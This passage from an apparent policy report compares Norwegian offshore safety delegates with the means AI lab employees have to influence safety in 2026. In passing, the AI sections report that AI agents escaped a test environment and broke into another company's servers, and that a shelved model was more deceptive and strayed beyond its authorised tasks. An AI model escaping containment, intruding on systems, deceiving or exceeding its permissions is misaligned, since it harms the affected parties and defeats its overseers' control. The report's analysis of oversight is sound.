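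When an employee is chair, the employees' side can in principle use the casting vote to impose a safety measure that every manager on the committee opposes. The employer's side can block such a measure when it holds the chair.

### How a halt works

A delegate's one strong power when acting alone is to halt work. *Section 6-3. The safety representative's right to halt dangerous work*, Arbeidstilsynet's English translation, allows this when the delegate considers that employees' life or health is in immediate danger and that nothing else can avert it. The halt may go only as far as the delegate thinks necessary. The Norwegian text is slightly more favourable to the delegate than the translation, because it refers to danger that other means cannot avert *at once*.

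The delegate must report the halt and the reason for it to the employer without delay. According to the preparatory documents for the Act, the two sides should normally try to solve the problem without involving the regulator. If the employer disagrees with the halt, the regulator (Havtil, for offshore work) decides whether work can resume. The Act sets no time limit, so the work stays halted until the regulator decides.

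In a July 2026 letter to Equinor, Havtil (2026) explained that the law leaves the decision to halt work to the delegate's judgement, so a delegate who believes there is an immediate danger may stop work even if there is none. Havtil then decides whether the danger objectively exists. A delegate can therefore act lawfully and still be overruled, which seems sensible because the delegate may have only minutes to decide and cannot wait for measurements.

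A delegate who halts work under section 6-3 is not liable for any resulting loss to the company. This protection matters offshore, where stopping work can be very expensive. Employers must not let the role worsen a delegate's working conditions, and the Act's whistleblowing rules prohibit retaliation against any employee who reports a danger to life or health. If an employee presents information that gives reason to believe the employer has retaliated, the employer must show otherwise.

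Every employee also has a duty to stop their own work if they think it cannot continue safely. The delegate's right is broader because it covers other people's work.

### The helicopter halt of July 2026

In autumn 2025 Equinor and another oil company, Vår Energi, began flying workers to some of their platforms in two Leonardo AW189 helicopters. Norwegian offshore transport had come to depend on a single type, the Sikorsky S-92, and spare parts for it were scarce. The new helicopters made about a tenth of each company's offshore flights.

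Passengers soon reported ringing in their ears, headaches and exhaustion. By July 2026 Equinor had registered 169 cases of noise problems, 129 of them involving tinnitus, according to the engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad's *Nye Equinor-helikoptre stanses på grunn av støy* (2026). Cabin noise measured 94 to 101 decibels, against about 90 in the older helicopters, and an increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound energy.

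The delegates tried the ordinary channels first. Equinor's offshore working environment committee discussed the AW189 helicopter and voted on it on 4 May, but flights continued. Havtil met the companies and their delegates four times between 27 May and 17 June. Technicians then modified both helicopters, and the companies planned to resume flights on 6 July. That day, the senior safety delegates at both companies halted all passenger transport in the AW189, and the companies used an older model, the AW139, instead.

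The companies argued that passengers who wore double hearing protection correctly were exposed to noise well within the legal limits, and that anyone still worried could ask for another helicopter. The delegates replied that people had developed symptoms while wearing the protection the companies required. Since nobody had established the cause and technical work was still under way, they argued that the precautionary principle should apply.

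Havtil lifted the halts a week later, as Stangeland (2026) reported on 13 July in *Verneombudene stoppet AW189*. Section 6-3 is meant for acute situations, when work must stop to prevent deaths or serious damage to health. In its decision on Vår Energi, Havtil (2026) concluded that there was no immediate danger within the meaning of the Act because the companies could avert it in other ways. It pointed to the modifications, the hearing protection, fitting tests for earplugs and, most importantly, the right to travel in a different helicopter. The decision applied only if everyone booked on an AW189 had that choice. Havtil did not find the noise harmless, and it agreed that a right to opt out would not remove the problem. The delegates could appeal to the Ministry of Energy within three weeks.

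Vår Energi's delegates had weakened their own case by writing, when they announced the halt, that their company had a sound arrangement in place and that they were acting "in solidarity" with colleagues at other companies. Three days later they withdrew that statement and said the halt concerned Vår Energi's own workers too. Havtil replied that delegates may halt work only if they really believe there is a danger, and that the law does not allow sympathy actions. The delegates also complained that management had refused to let an extraordinary meeting of the working environment committee vote on the helicopter. Havtil recorded that complaint but did not rule on it.

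The unions were not convinced. Per Steinar Stamnes, who leads the offshore branch of the union Styrke at Equinor, said that Havtil was in practice accepting that employees would get tinnitus. Stamnes also argued in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Equinor får bruke bråkete helikopter* (2026) that the company could not leave it to individual workers to decide whether to take the risk. A colleague predicted that many would find it hard to say no.

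There was some basis for that concern. An Equinor passenger who wanted to opt out had to call a phone line and then talk to a company safety representative. Anyone still worried was then offered a conversation with a company doctor. Equinor said this was meant to help people make an informed choice, and that the decision would follow the employee's wishes. Havtil considered this a low threshold. Vår Energi's employees only had to send an email to opt out.

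*Blir syke av offshore-pendling* (Vadla, 2026), a report for the broadcaster NRK, says that ten days after Havtil lifted the halts, 20 employees of the two companies were on sick leave after flying in the AW189. One was the senior safety delegate on the Snorre B platform, who had come home from a trip with tinnitus and damaged hearing in both ears. He had flown out in May, before the halt, so Havtil's decision to lift it could not have caused his injury.

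In September, some of Havtil's own inspectors asked not to fly in the AW189 when leaving the Snorre A platform, but they flew in it because no other transport was available, according to *Tilsynsansatte ville ikke fly omstridt helikopter* (Fenstad, 2026). They did not have the choice on which Havtil had based its July decision.

Havtil changed its approach the same month. It met the companies' top managers, asked them to assess whether the flights were acceptable and gave notice of orders to investigate the reported health problems, with a short deadline. Styrke's *Havtil varsler pålegg etter støyutfordringer i AW189-helikoptre* (2026) welcomed this but said the flights should have stopped in the meantime. On 9 October Equinor announced that it would take the AW189 out of service from the following Monday to improve its soundproofing. By then, Equinor had registered more than 285 reports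 of hearing problems or other reactions, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Equinor setter omstridt helikopter på bakken* (2026).

The helicopters were still grounded in early December. Styrke's *Mer bruk av AW139, mens storebroren står på bakken* (2026) attributes the noise to a newly developed cabin lining that did not dampen sound well enough, and says the grounding followed an agreement between the union and Equinor.

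The later grounding does not prove that Havtil misapplied the law in July. A helicopter can be too noisy for regular use without putting anyone in the immediate danger that section 6-3 requires. Havtil also had good reason to reject solidarity as a ground for halting work, because employers would be much less willing to accept the power if delegates could use it as a form of strike.

Havtil's handling of the facts is easier to criticise. It relied on the companies' descriptions of how opting out would work, a reliance similar to the one on written assurances that the Auditor General had criticised seven years earlier. In July it noted that Equinor had concentrated on reducing cabin noise without also looking for an explanation of the tinnitus cases, but it did not give notice of orders on that point until September.

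The regulator's check on the delegates' power was quick but covered only a narrow question. The working environment committee handles harm that builds up slowly or has an uncertain cause, as does Havtil through its ordinary orders. In this case, it took from the spring until October to ground the helicopter through those routes.

### How Britain and the United States do it

Britain and the United States strengthened workers' role in offshore safety after major disasters. Britain adopted regulations on safety representatives in 1989, a year after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The US offshore safety regulator added rules on stopping work and employee participation in 2013, three years after the *Deepwater Horizon* rig exploded and killed 11.

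| | Norway | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who represents workers** | Delegates elected by employees | Representatives elected by everyone working on the installation | No elected representatives required |
| **Joint committee** | Equal seats; can order safety measures | Chaired by the installation manager; advisory | None required |
| **Who can halt other people's work by law** | A safety delegate | No worker representative | Anyone who sees an imminent danger |
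| **Who decides when work resumes** | Havtil, if the employer objects | The company | A person chosen by the operator |

Under the British regulations, contractors' staff vote and stand for election alongside the operator's employees. This is an advantage because contractors do much of the work offshore. Representatives can investigate hazards, inspect the installation, see the safety case and contact government inspectors. But they cannot stop a job, and if the manager disagrees with them, they can only complain to an inspector. The law protects an individual employee who leaves a place of serious and imminent danger. Many companies also let anyone stop a job, but a company can change that policy.

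The British offshore system also gives unions no formal role in choosing representatives, although recognised unions have been able to appoint them on land since the 1970s. The 1989 regulations did not protect representatives from being dismissed or punished for doing their job, and Parliament added that protection in 1992. This mattered most to contractors' workers, who feared that an operator would tell their employer they were "not required back".

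The American rule is broader than Norway's in two ways. It requires operators to give everyone on a facility, including contractors, the authority to stop work, and it covers serious harm to the environment as well as to people. A Norwegian delegate can invoke section 6-3 only when employees are in danger. That limit would matter at an AI lab, where most of the people at risk may be outside the company.

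In the United States, however, the operator writes the stop-work procedures and chooses the person with "ultimate work authority", who decides when the danger is over. That decision must be in writing, but no outside body has to review it. A crew that disagrees can report its concerns to the regulator, though the work may already have resumed.

The American rule also requires operators to consult employees on their safety programme and to have a written plan for doing so, but it does not require elections or give workers any votes. Operators must promise that nobody will suffer for stopping work, but this promise is part of a company procedure, which is weaker than a legal right. After *Deepwater Horizon*, the House of Representatives passed a bill to protect offshore whistleblowers, but it never became law.

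### Where the Norwegian system is weak

The Safety Forum, where unions, employers and Havtil discuss safety problems, has examined how well participation works. According to Havtil's summary of the forum's report, the parties agreed that participation generally works well in the oil and gas industry but varies a good deal. The problems are greater further down the supply chain, and the employees' side was particularly concerned about temporary and hired workers. The delegate system works best for people who stay in one place long enough to know their delegate. Workers on short contracts may not know theirs, and may also depend on their current managers for the next job.

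The helicopter case shows that contractors' workers can be less well protected even when they have the same formal rights. Norwegian law requires employers to look after the working environment of people they don't employ, and Equinor's opt-out applied to contractors. But when flights were due to resume, Equinor was still preparing its suppliers' health services to handle requests. Until they were ready, contractors' workers had to arrange other transport through an Equinor representative.

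Some companies have also found it harder to recruit delegates. Participants in the Safety Forum's discussions suggested reasons such as the workload, a lack of time and recognition, and possible damage to a delegate's career. These are impressions rather than survey results, but the last is worrying because the law is supposed to prevent it. A delegate can challenge a dismissal or pay cut fairly easily, but it is much harder to prove that they missed a promotion because they were a delegate. The Forum found that working environment committees were also uneven, differing widely between companies and within the same company over time.

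Finally, consultation can come too late to change much. Equinor and Leonardo developed this version of the AW189 together, including the lining that Styrke blames for the noise. Any consultation before the purchase did not prevent the problem. By the time Equinor's committee voted on 4 May, the helicopters had been in service for about six months, and the remaining options were to rebuild the cabins, improve the hearing protection or find other helicopters.

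## What employees of AI labs can do about safety

None of the main AI laws gives employees anything like a Norwegian safety delegate's right to stop work. Staff who think their company is taking a dangerous risk can report it internally or to an authority, sign an open letter, resign, or organise a union. Employees of the leading labs tried all of these in 2026. Public pressure brought the clearest results, mostly changes in the policies companies supported. Employees did not stop a model's release against management's wishes in any of the year's best-known disputes.

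### Laws that protect people who report

| | Whom it protects | What they can report | Where they can report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act | The attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with authority to investigate |
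| **EU whistleblower directive** | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act, since August 2026 | The company or the authorities; the public only in limited circumstances |
| **Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act** | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers from AI that a company has failed to address, and security weaknesses that could let foreigners steal the technology | Federal authorities, Congress, or managers |

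SB 53 is the most specific of the three. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" includes a developer losing control of a model that then injures someone. Developers may not retaliate against an employee for a protected report or use a contract to prevent one. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with directors and officers at least quarterly. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

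These provisions do not cover contractors or an engineer whose job does not involve severe risks. An older Californian law protects employees generally, but only when they report a suspected breach of the law, and a dangerous decision may be legal. Neither law protects someone who takes a concern to a journalist or to an outside safety organisation.

The EU directive covers more people and lets them go straight to the authorities. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, runs an online channel for anonymous reports. Workers who go public get the directive's protection only if an earlier report did not lead to proper action, the public faces an imminent danger, or reporting to the authorities would be useless or risky. The EU's Code of Practice encourages AI companies to remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year.

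Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the American bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would fill a gap in state law by protecting people who report a serious danger even when the company has broken no rule.

It is too early to tell how well SB 53's protections work. They took effect in January 2026, and the attorney general does not have to start publishing yearly summaries of employees' reports until 2027.

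An older case shows why such protections matter even when an employee reports only to the company's own board. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo criticising the company's security and shared it with the board after a major security incident. According to his side of the story, which the blogger thezvi summarises in *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI reprimanded him for doing so, later fired him for allegedly leaking information, and told him it would not have fired him without the memo. Under SB 53, a similar memo could count as a protected report if its author reasonably believed that the security weaknesses it described created a catastrophic risk.

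### The July petition

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About a week later, employees of competing labs published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

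In *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, Washenko (2026) reported about a thousand signatures on 28 July. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduced an early breakdown with 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind lab. These were roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff, although the staff numbers came from LinkedIn and are approximate.

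OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its head of safety. Many managers agreed with their employees, so the petition is little evidence of whether employees can overrule them. It did show that people at rival companies could take a common position on a subject where each company fears acting alone.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligent AI, thought the petition was far too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. thezvi also wanted stronger language, but defended the petition's ambiguity because it let people sign without agreeing on how serious the danger was.

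By September the petition had more than 1,300 signatures. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that growing concern among staff was part of the reason OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents involving their models. The pauses were limited. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

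### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 7 September he announced his resignation on social media and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff did not understand how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing because they expected any rival to behave worse.

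Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before Coxon did. In a single week in February 2026, at least four senior people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026), including the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, who published a two-page letter with footnotes. Coxon's departure was unusual because colleagues who were staying at Anthropic confirmed parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

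These statements, which Anthropic evidently allowed, gave outsiders better evidence of what people inside the company believed. There is less evidence that the statements changed any particular decision about a model. Someone who resigns loses access to the tests and meetings where the next decision will be made, as well as their pay and perhaps some of their shares.

One resignation did lead a company to consider changing its rules. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, left over the company's military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, published in October). She also published her employment agreement, which barred researchers from making negative comments about DeepMind for life. Two weeks later, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described growing frustration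 with such restrictions among the London staff. By December, DeepMind was looking at amending existing contracts (Steinhorn, 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*).

### OpenAI's political spending

Staff pressure also extended to a promised political donation that seemingly had little to do with model safety. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation or limits on new data centres (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). Some OpenAI researchers openly criticised the group. By August, the employees' own political donations resembled those of Anthropic's staff more than those of their boss (Pho and Waldron, 2026, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*).

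At the end of September it emerged that Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give the second $25 million. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, quotes Brockman as saying it had become "so much of a distraction". Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, uses internal messages to credit the employees for his decision.

Employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, California's bill on independent auditing. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), a company spokesperson said that staff debate was welcome but that the technology's rapid progress ultimately determined the company's positions. Executives were also reacting to a growing public backlash against AI, so the employees'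 influence is hard to isolate. It is clearest in the case of the donation, because staff had made a specific objection and Brockman's explanation acknowledged the trouble the donation had caused.

AI lab employees' influence depends on how hard they are to replace. Top AI researchers are scarce, and Curi reports pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for a few of them. Ignoring a junior tester is less risky for an executive than ignoring a famous scientist, even if the tester has found the more serious problem. Norwegian safety delegates have the same legal powers no matter how easy they are to replace.

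### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the end of September. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, and Axios covered them the next day. Many accounts date from 9 October because the three published a letter on the 8th and OpenAI publicly defended its decision on the 9th.

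OpenAI first said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. It later alleged a pattern of misconduct and a "breach of trust", and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not publish details of what each person had done.

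The dismissed researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their version in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They say they never knowingly dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and they deny being the source of a press report about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor.

Their cases differ. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says the company told him orally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, and gave no further details. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). OpenAI has not publicly linked the dismissals to METR. However, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI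 Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the first reports concerned confidential information that the three had allegedly shared with an outside AI safety organisation.

Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still read a model's reasoning and notice when it plans something harmful. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and that senior people at OpenAI knew about the work. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she says she had permission to use for recruiting. She says the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked, and that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

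Nobody outside the company can yet tell which account is right. Korbak's role explains why he was in contact with METR, but it doesn't show whether he shared more than he should have. OpenAI had good reason to protect confidential information, especially while investigating a security incident, but it asked the public to accept a serious accusation without seeing any evidence. Korbak and colleagues admit that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along, so an employee could have broken a rule without knowing it, or the company could have applied one it had only just made.

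Whichever side is right about the dismissals, employees who do not know why their colleagues were dismissed may avoid outside evaluators altogether, even when talking to them is allowed. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to write clear rules for working with these organisations, and to keep its September promise to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to that of its own employees.

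SB 53 would probably not have protected a report made only to METR, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. Norwegian delegates have a safer way to reach someone outside the company, because an employer cannot end their private meetings with Havtil by cancelling a contract.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's staff in London have gone further towards forming a union than those at any other leading lab. Their campaign began in February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons. They object mainly to Google's agreements with the American and Israeli militaries.

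In May 2026, DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU), rather than the whole staff, voted by 98% to seek recognition, according to the union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The CWU and another union, Unite, then asked Google to recognise them voluntarily. Fortune (2026) reported that they would represent around 1,000 staff.

On 20 May, Google rejected a move by DeepMind's UK staff to unionise but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks did not produce an agreement. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as a box-ticking exercise. Google replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to both employees who wanted a union and those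 who did not.

On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that decides disputes over union recognition. WIRED, which saw the application, reported that the unions asked the committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) summarises WIRED's story. If the staff vote for recognition, Google must by law accept the result.

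The same unions had applied to the committee before. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records decisions on an application involving Google UK Limited from November 2025, a year before this one. The earlier application had not brought recognition by the following May, when neither Google UK nor DeepMind had a recognised union.

The vote had not taken place by 1 December. Organisers expected it within months and hoped that more than half of the staff would take part. Steinhorn says the union would represent 1,200 people, while WIRED reported about 1,000 in product-focused roles. Steinhorn also gives 1,200 as the size of the whole London office, so the larger figure may include everyone there. WIRED's figure is probably the better guide to the size of the group named in the application.

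*Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, including the one at King's Cross in London, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces.

### Can they bargain about projects?

In an email to all of DeepMind's UK staff, the organisers wrote, "we want a say in how AI is developed and deployed". They hope to win the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, such as technology that could help a government kill civilians indiscriminately or spy on them. They also want Google to withdraw from the military contracts.

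DeepMind's management argues that staff can negotiate over things like holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. This is largely correct about what British law can force an employer to negotiate. A union that wins recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee gains a right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. The company and union can agree to discuss other subjects, but Google could refuse.

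The right to refuse a project seems easier to win than an end to Google's military contracts. It can be written into an individual's terms of employment, and British law protects strikes mainly when they concern terms and conditions or similar workplace matters. A strike held only to make Google cancel a military contract would have much weaker legal protection.

Recognition would also let the unions appoint safety representatives, a power that has had little attention. Their role would be closer to that of Norway's safety delegates than any role at an AI lab is now. But their job is to protect employees' health and safety at work, which does not obviously include protecting the public from a model.

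### Whether a union would make AI safer

Supporters of organising argue that researchers see dangers before outsiders do, but that one who speaks up alone can lose their job. The OpenAI dismissals may have reminded researchers of this risk. A union can pay for legal advice, speak for people who want to remain anonymous, and carry on when an individual leaves. DeepMind's researchers are also hard to replace, and the company worries about losing them. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies could not withstand a strike because their systems need constant maintenance. Some of her former colleagues think they should organise now, before AI automates enough of their work to weaken their position.

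But a union represents its members, and their interests may differ from the public's. Members with valuable shares could vote against delaying a profitable model. A union could also focus on pay or job security, which matter to more of its members than the details of a dangerous-capability test. The union campaign at DeepMind is mainly about military uses, so its success would not necessarily give more power to people worried about losing control of AI. Norway reduced this problem by giving elected delegates specific legal duties on safety, separate from wage bargaining.

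It is also unclear how far the campaign will spread. Its organisers hope to create a model for staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain. One organiser told Steinhorn that American AI workers worried more about human extinction than about military contracts, and thought this might lead to a separate union movement. Some Anthropic employees were reportedly interested, partly because they feared that the company's governance would concentrate power. In the United States only 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union.

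Norway's experience offers only limited support for organising, because its offshore unions also had the backing of the law and a regulator. A recognised union at DeepMind would have members who understood the technology, but it would still need Google's agreement to discuss most decisions about models.

### A planned release that breaks the framework

An example shows the differences most clearly. Suppose an evaluator tests whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon. The lab's safety framework requires outside experts to spend three weeks trying to defeat the safeguards on any model above a certain level of ability before the lab releases it. The new model is above that level, but the experts have had only two days, and management plans to release it in ten days.

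In California, the evaluator can tell a manager or use the anonymous channel. SB 53 should cover the evaluator because the job includes assessing severe risks. Breaching the framework can also violate the Act, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

SB 53 protects reports that a developer *has* violated it, but this release is only planned. Until the release, the evaluator may have to argue that the company is already departing from its framework or that its plans create a specific and substantial danger. Management could also change the framework. SB 53 requires the company to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but does not require outside approval.

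The evaluator can also go to the attorney general. This may help if officials respond quickly, but the main sanction under SB 53 is a fine, not an order to delay the release. The internal channel might be even slower, because the first monthly update could arrive after the model is in use.

**In London**, British whistleblowing law would protect a report to the employer if the evaluator reasonably believed that it was in the public interest and showed a danger to people or a breach of a legal duty. The duty can come from foreign law and the breach can be one that is likely to happen, so the law could cover a report that a release ten days away is likely to breach SB 53 or the EU's AI Act. A contract can't prevent a protected report, even if it includes a lifelong ban on criticism.

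It is harder to know where to go next because Britain has no regulator with general responsibility for the safety of frontier models. The evaluator could write to the EU's AI Office, but British law sets stricter conditions for protecting reports to bodies that are not on its official list. A union official could accompany the evaluator to a grievance hearing even if Google did not recognise the union, but neither of them could delay the release.

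The nearest case on a Norwegian platform would be a plan to restart production after major modifications, before the crew had finished the fire-water tests required by the company's own procedures. The safety delegate should have had a say during planning, and Havtil, the regulator, should see any objections before the restart, because the application for its consent includes a statement from the employees.

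If managers still wanted to go ahead, the delegate could take the matter to the working environment committee or to Havtil. As a last resort, a delegate who believed workers were in immediate danger could halt the restart, and managers would have to persuade Havtil to lift the halt.

This last power would not fit AI labs well, because the harm would fall mainly on the public and might come months after the release. A halt would probably fail the test of immediate danger to employees, as it did in the helicopter case. Even before the question of a halt arises, the evaluator has no formal role in the decision, and no regulator has to consider the evaluator's objection before the release goes ahead.

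### When management stops a release

Labs sometimes stop releases themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

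This is good evidence that safety tests can change a commercial decision. The staff who designed and ran the tests may have had a lot of influence. But the decision belonged to management, which had set the standard, judged whether the model met it and could have released the model anyway. An employee who disagreed could have reported a suspected breach of the law or tried to change executives' minds, but could not have halted the release while a regulator examined the dispute.

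OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its managers again decided when it was ready.

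## The standing forums where regulator, employers and unions meet

Norwegian unions and employers meet with Havtil in two national forums to take up poor regulations and problems that many companies share, which a safety delegate at a single workplace can't deal with. The Regulatory Forum has discussed the rules since 1986, and the Safety Forum has discussed safety and working conditions across the industry since 2000. Both forums give advice but can't change a rule or order a company to do anything.

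### Who meets and what they discuss

Havtil's director general, Sigve Knudsen, chairs the Safety Forum. In March 2026 its members came from three employers' associations and nine unions or groups of unions. Havtil's published mandate calls for managers, safety specialists and "key decision-makers", presumably so that those attending can commit their organisations. The Ministry of Energy attends as an observer. The forum deals mainly with major accidents and harm to workers' health. It discusses contracts, costs and other business conditions only for their effect on safety.

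The Regulatory Forum, too, is chaired by a Havtil official and has the ministry as an observer. Knudsen led it for ten years before becoming director general, according to the minutes of his last meeting (Havtil, 2025). Havtil says members discuss new rules and how existing ones work in practice. The members include employers, unions and the government agencies responsible for pollution, shipping, radiation and health.

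In most Norwegian industries, unions and employers comment on a draft rule when the government publishes it for public consultation. Offshore, they see important drafts earlier, according to *Sikkerhet og arbeidsmiljø i havindustriene på norsk sokkel* (2026), a report by a joint working group that the Ministry of Energy (Energidepartementet) appointed. The head start is short. In 2026 Havtil presented its yearly changes to the forum on 2 June, took members' comments until 16 June and opened the public consultation on 25 June. It reissued the proposals on 1 July because it had accidentally left out some changes to the guidance on new technology, according to its *Revidert høring av endringer i HMS-regelverket for petroleumsvirksomheten* (2026).

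Havtil then decides what goes into the regulations it issues, while the government decides on the Framework Regulations above them. Members have no veto. In March 2024 the offshore union SAFE asked for a change to the rules on hot surfaces in lifeboats, and Havtil left it out of the yearly updates. SAFE raised the matter again at the meeting on 4 March 2026. The next day, after a two-year wait, SAFE got a full explanation from Havtil that the regulations already required fire protection and control of ignition sources. Havtil added the explanation to its *Referat fra møte i Regelverksforum 4. mars 2026* (2026).

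### One item: workers' say in AI

In 2022 the Safety Forum published a report on how digital technology affects safety and cooperation between employers and unions. When the directors of Havtil and the Labour Inspection Authority met in September 2025, both agencies were still worried that workers had too little say in how companies developed and introduced AI. The directors thought the problem would be difficult to solve through working environment committees and the 40-hour course for delegates, so they agreed that Havtil should take it to the Safety Forum to avoid delay.

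On 6 November Havtil told the forum that it had found little effort to strengthen participation since 2022. It asked members to report what their organisations were doing and to specify when and how workers should take part. Only the shipowners' association and the unions Tekna and SAFE replied. Bergh (2026) summarised the replies in *Arbeidstakermedvirkning i utvikling og bruk av nye teknologier som KI* for the next meeting, on 25 March. Companies were doing little to work out how to involve employees in practice, and Havtil had not found a clear improvement across the industry in its audits.

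Havtil proposed a joint statement. Its draft recommended procedures for involving workers, checklists of questions from employees, and shared training. According to Havtil's *Møtereferat* (2026), awareness of the subject was growing, and Havtil would write a text everyone could support and bring it to the next meeting.

That is a modest result after more than three years. The discussion showed that the industry had done little, and it put on record that most members, on both sides, had stayed silent. The regulations already require companies to involve workers, so Havtil can enforce that duty without the forum's agreement.

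### One rule change: housing workers on ships

Since 2019 oil companies have been able to house workers on ships connected to a platform by a gangway, but only if the platform is a "simpler" one, typically without its own living quarters. Maritime rules apply to the ships. Offshore Norge, the employers' association, wanted this option for every installation. Its proposed wording (Offshore Norge, 2024) only removes the word "simpler" from the existing rule, which appears in its *SOV seminar* (2024). The Working Environment Act would still apply to workers living on the ships.

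Offshore Norge told the Regulatory Forum about the project in June 2024. In its plan, Offshore Norge acknowledged that the forum had to consider any proposal, and it arranged seminars for union representatives who did not sit on the forum. Havtil sent the ministry a first assessment of the safety consequences in April 2025.

That November the forum held a workshop on the subject. According to Havtil's *Referat fra møte i Regelverksforum 26* (2025), DNV presented a report for Offshore Norge, and the risk analyst Jan Erik Vinnem presented one for SAFE. Members had until mid-January to send written comments, and Havtil then updated its assessment.

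The ministry decided the next step. On 2 June 2026 it told the forum that it had given Havtil until 15 November to draft rules for possible wider use of the ships (Havtil, *Referat fra møte i Regelverksforum 2. juni 2026*, 2026). The forum was to be involved before the draft went to the ministry, and a public consultation would follow. In July the trade site Petro.no reported that the government was opening the way for more use of such ships (*Regjeringen åpner for større bruk av walk-to-work på norsk sokkel*, 2026). Havtil had already said that the rules could not change before 2027.

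SAFE could bring its own expert before the regulator alongside the industry's, which an ordinary consultation rarely allows, but it had no power to stop the ministry from asking for a draft.

At the same June meeting, Havtil told members that it was asking the oil companies about noise in their new helicopters and waiting for the aviation authority to explain which limits applied. Five weeks later, safety delegates halted the flights. Members had the information early, but acting on it was up to the companies and Havtil.

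### Working Together for Safety

Employers and unions have also run Working Together for Safety (*Samarbeid for Sikkerhet*) since 2001. Offshore Norge hosts it, the employers' associations pay for it, and Havtil is only an observer. It makes safety films and recommends good practice, such as how to do a dangerous job. Companies can get practical advice from it without waiting for a new regulation.

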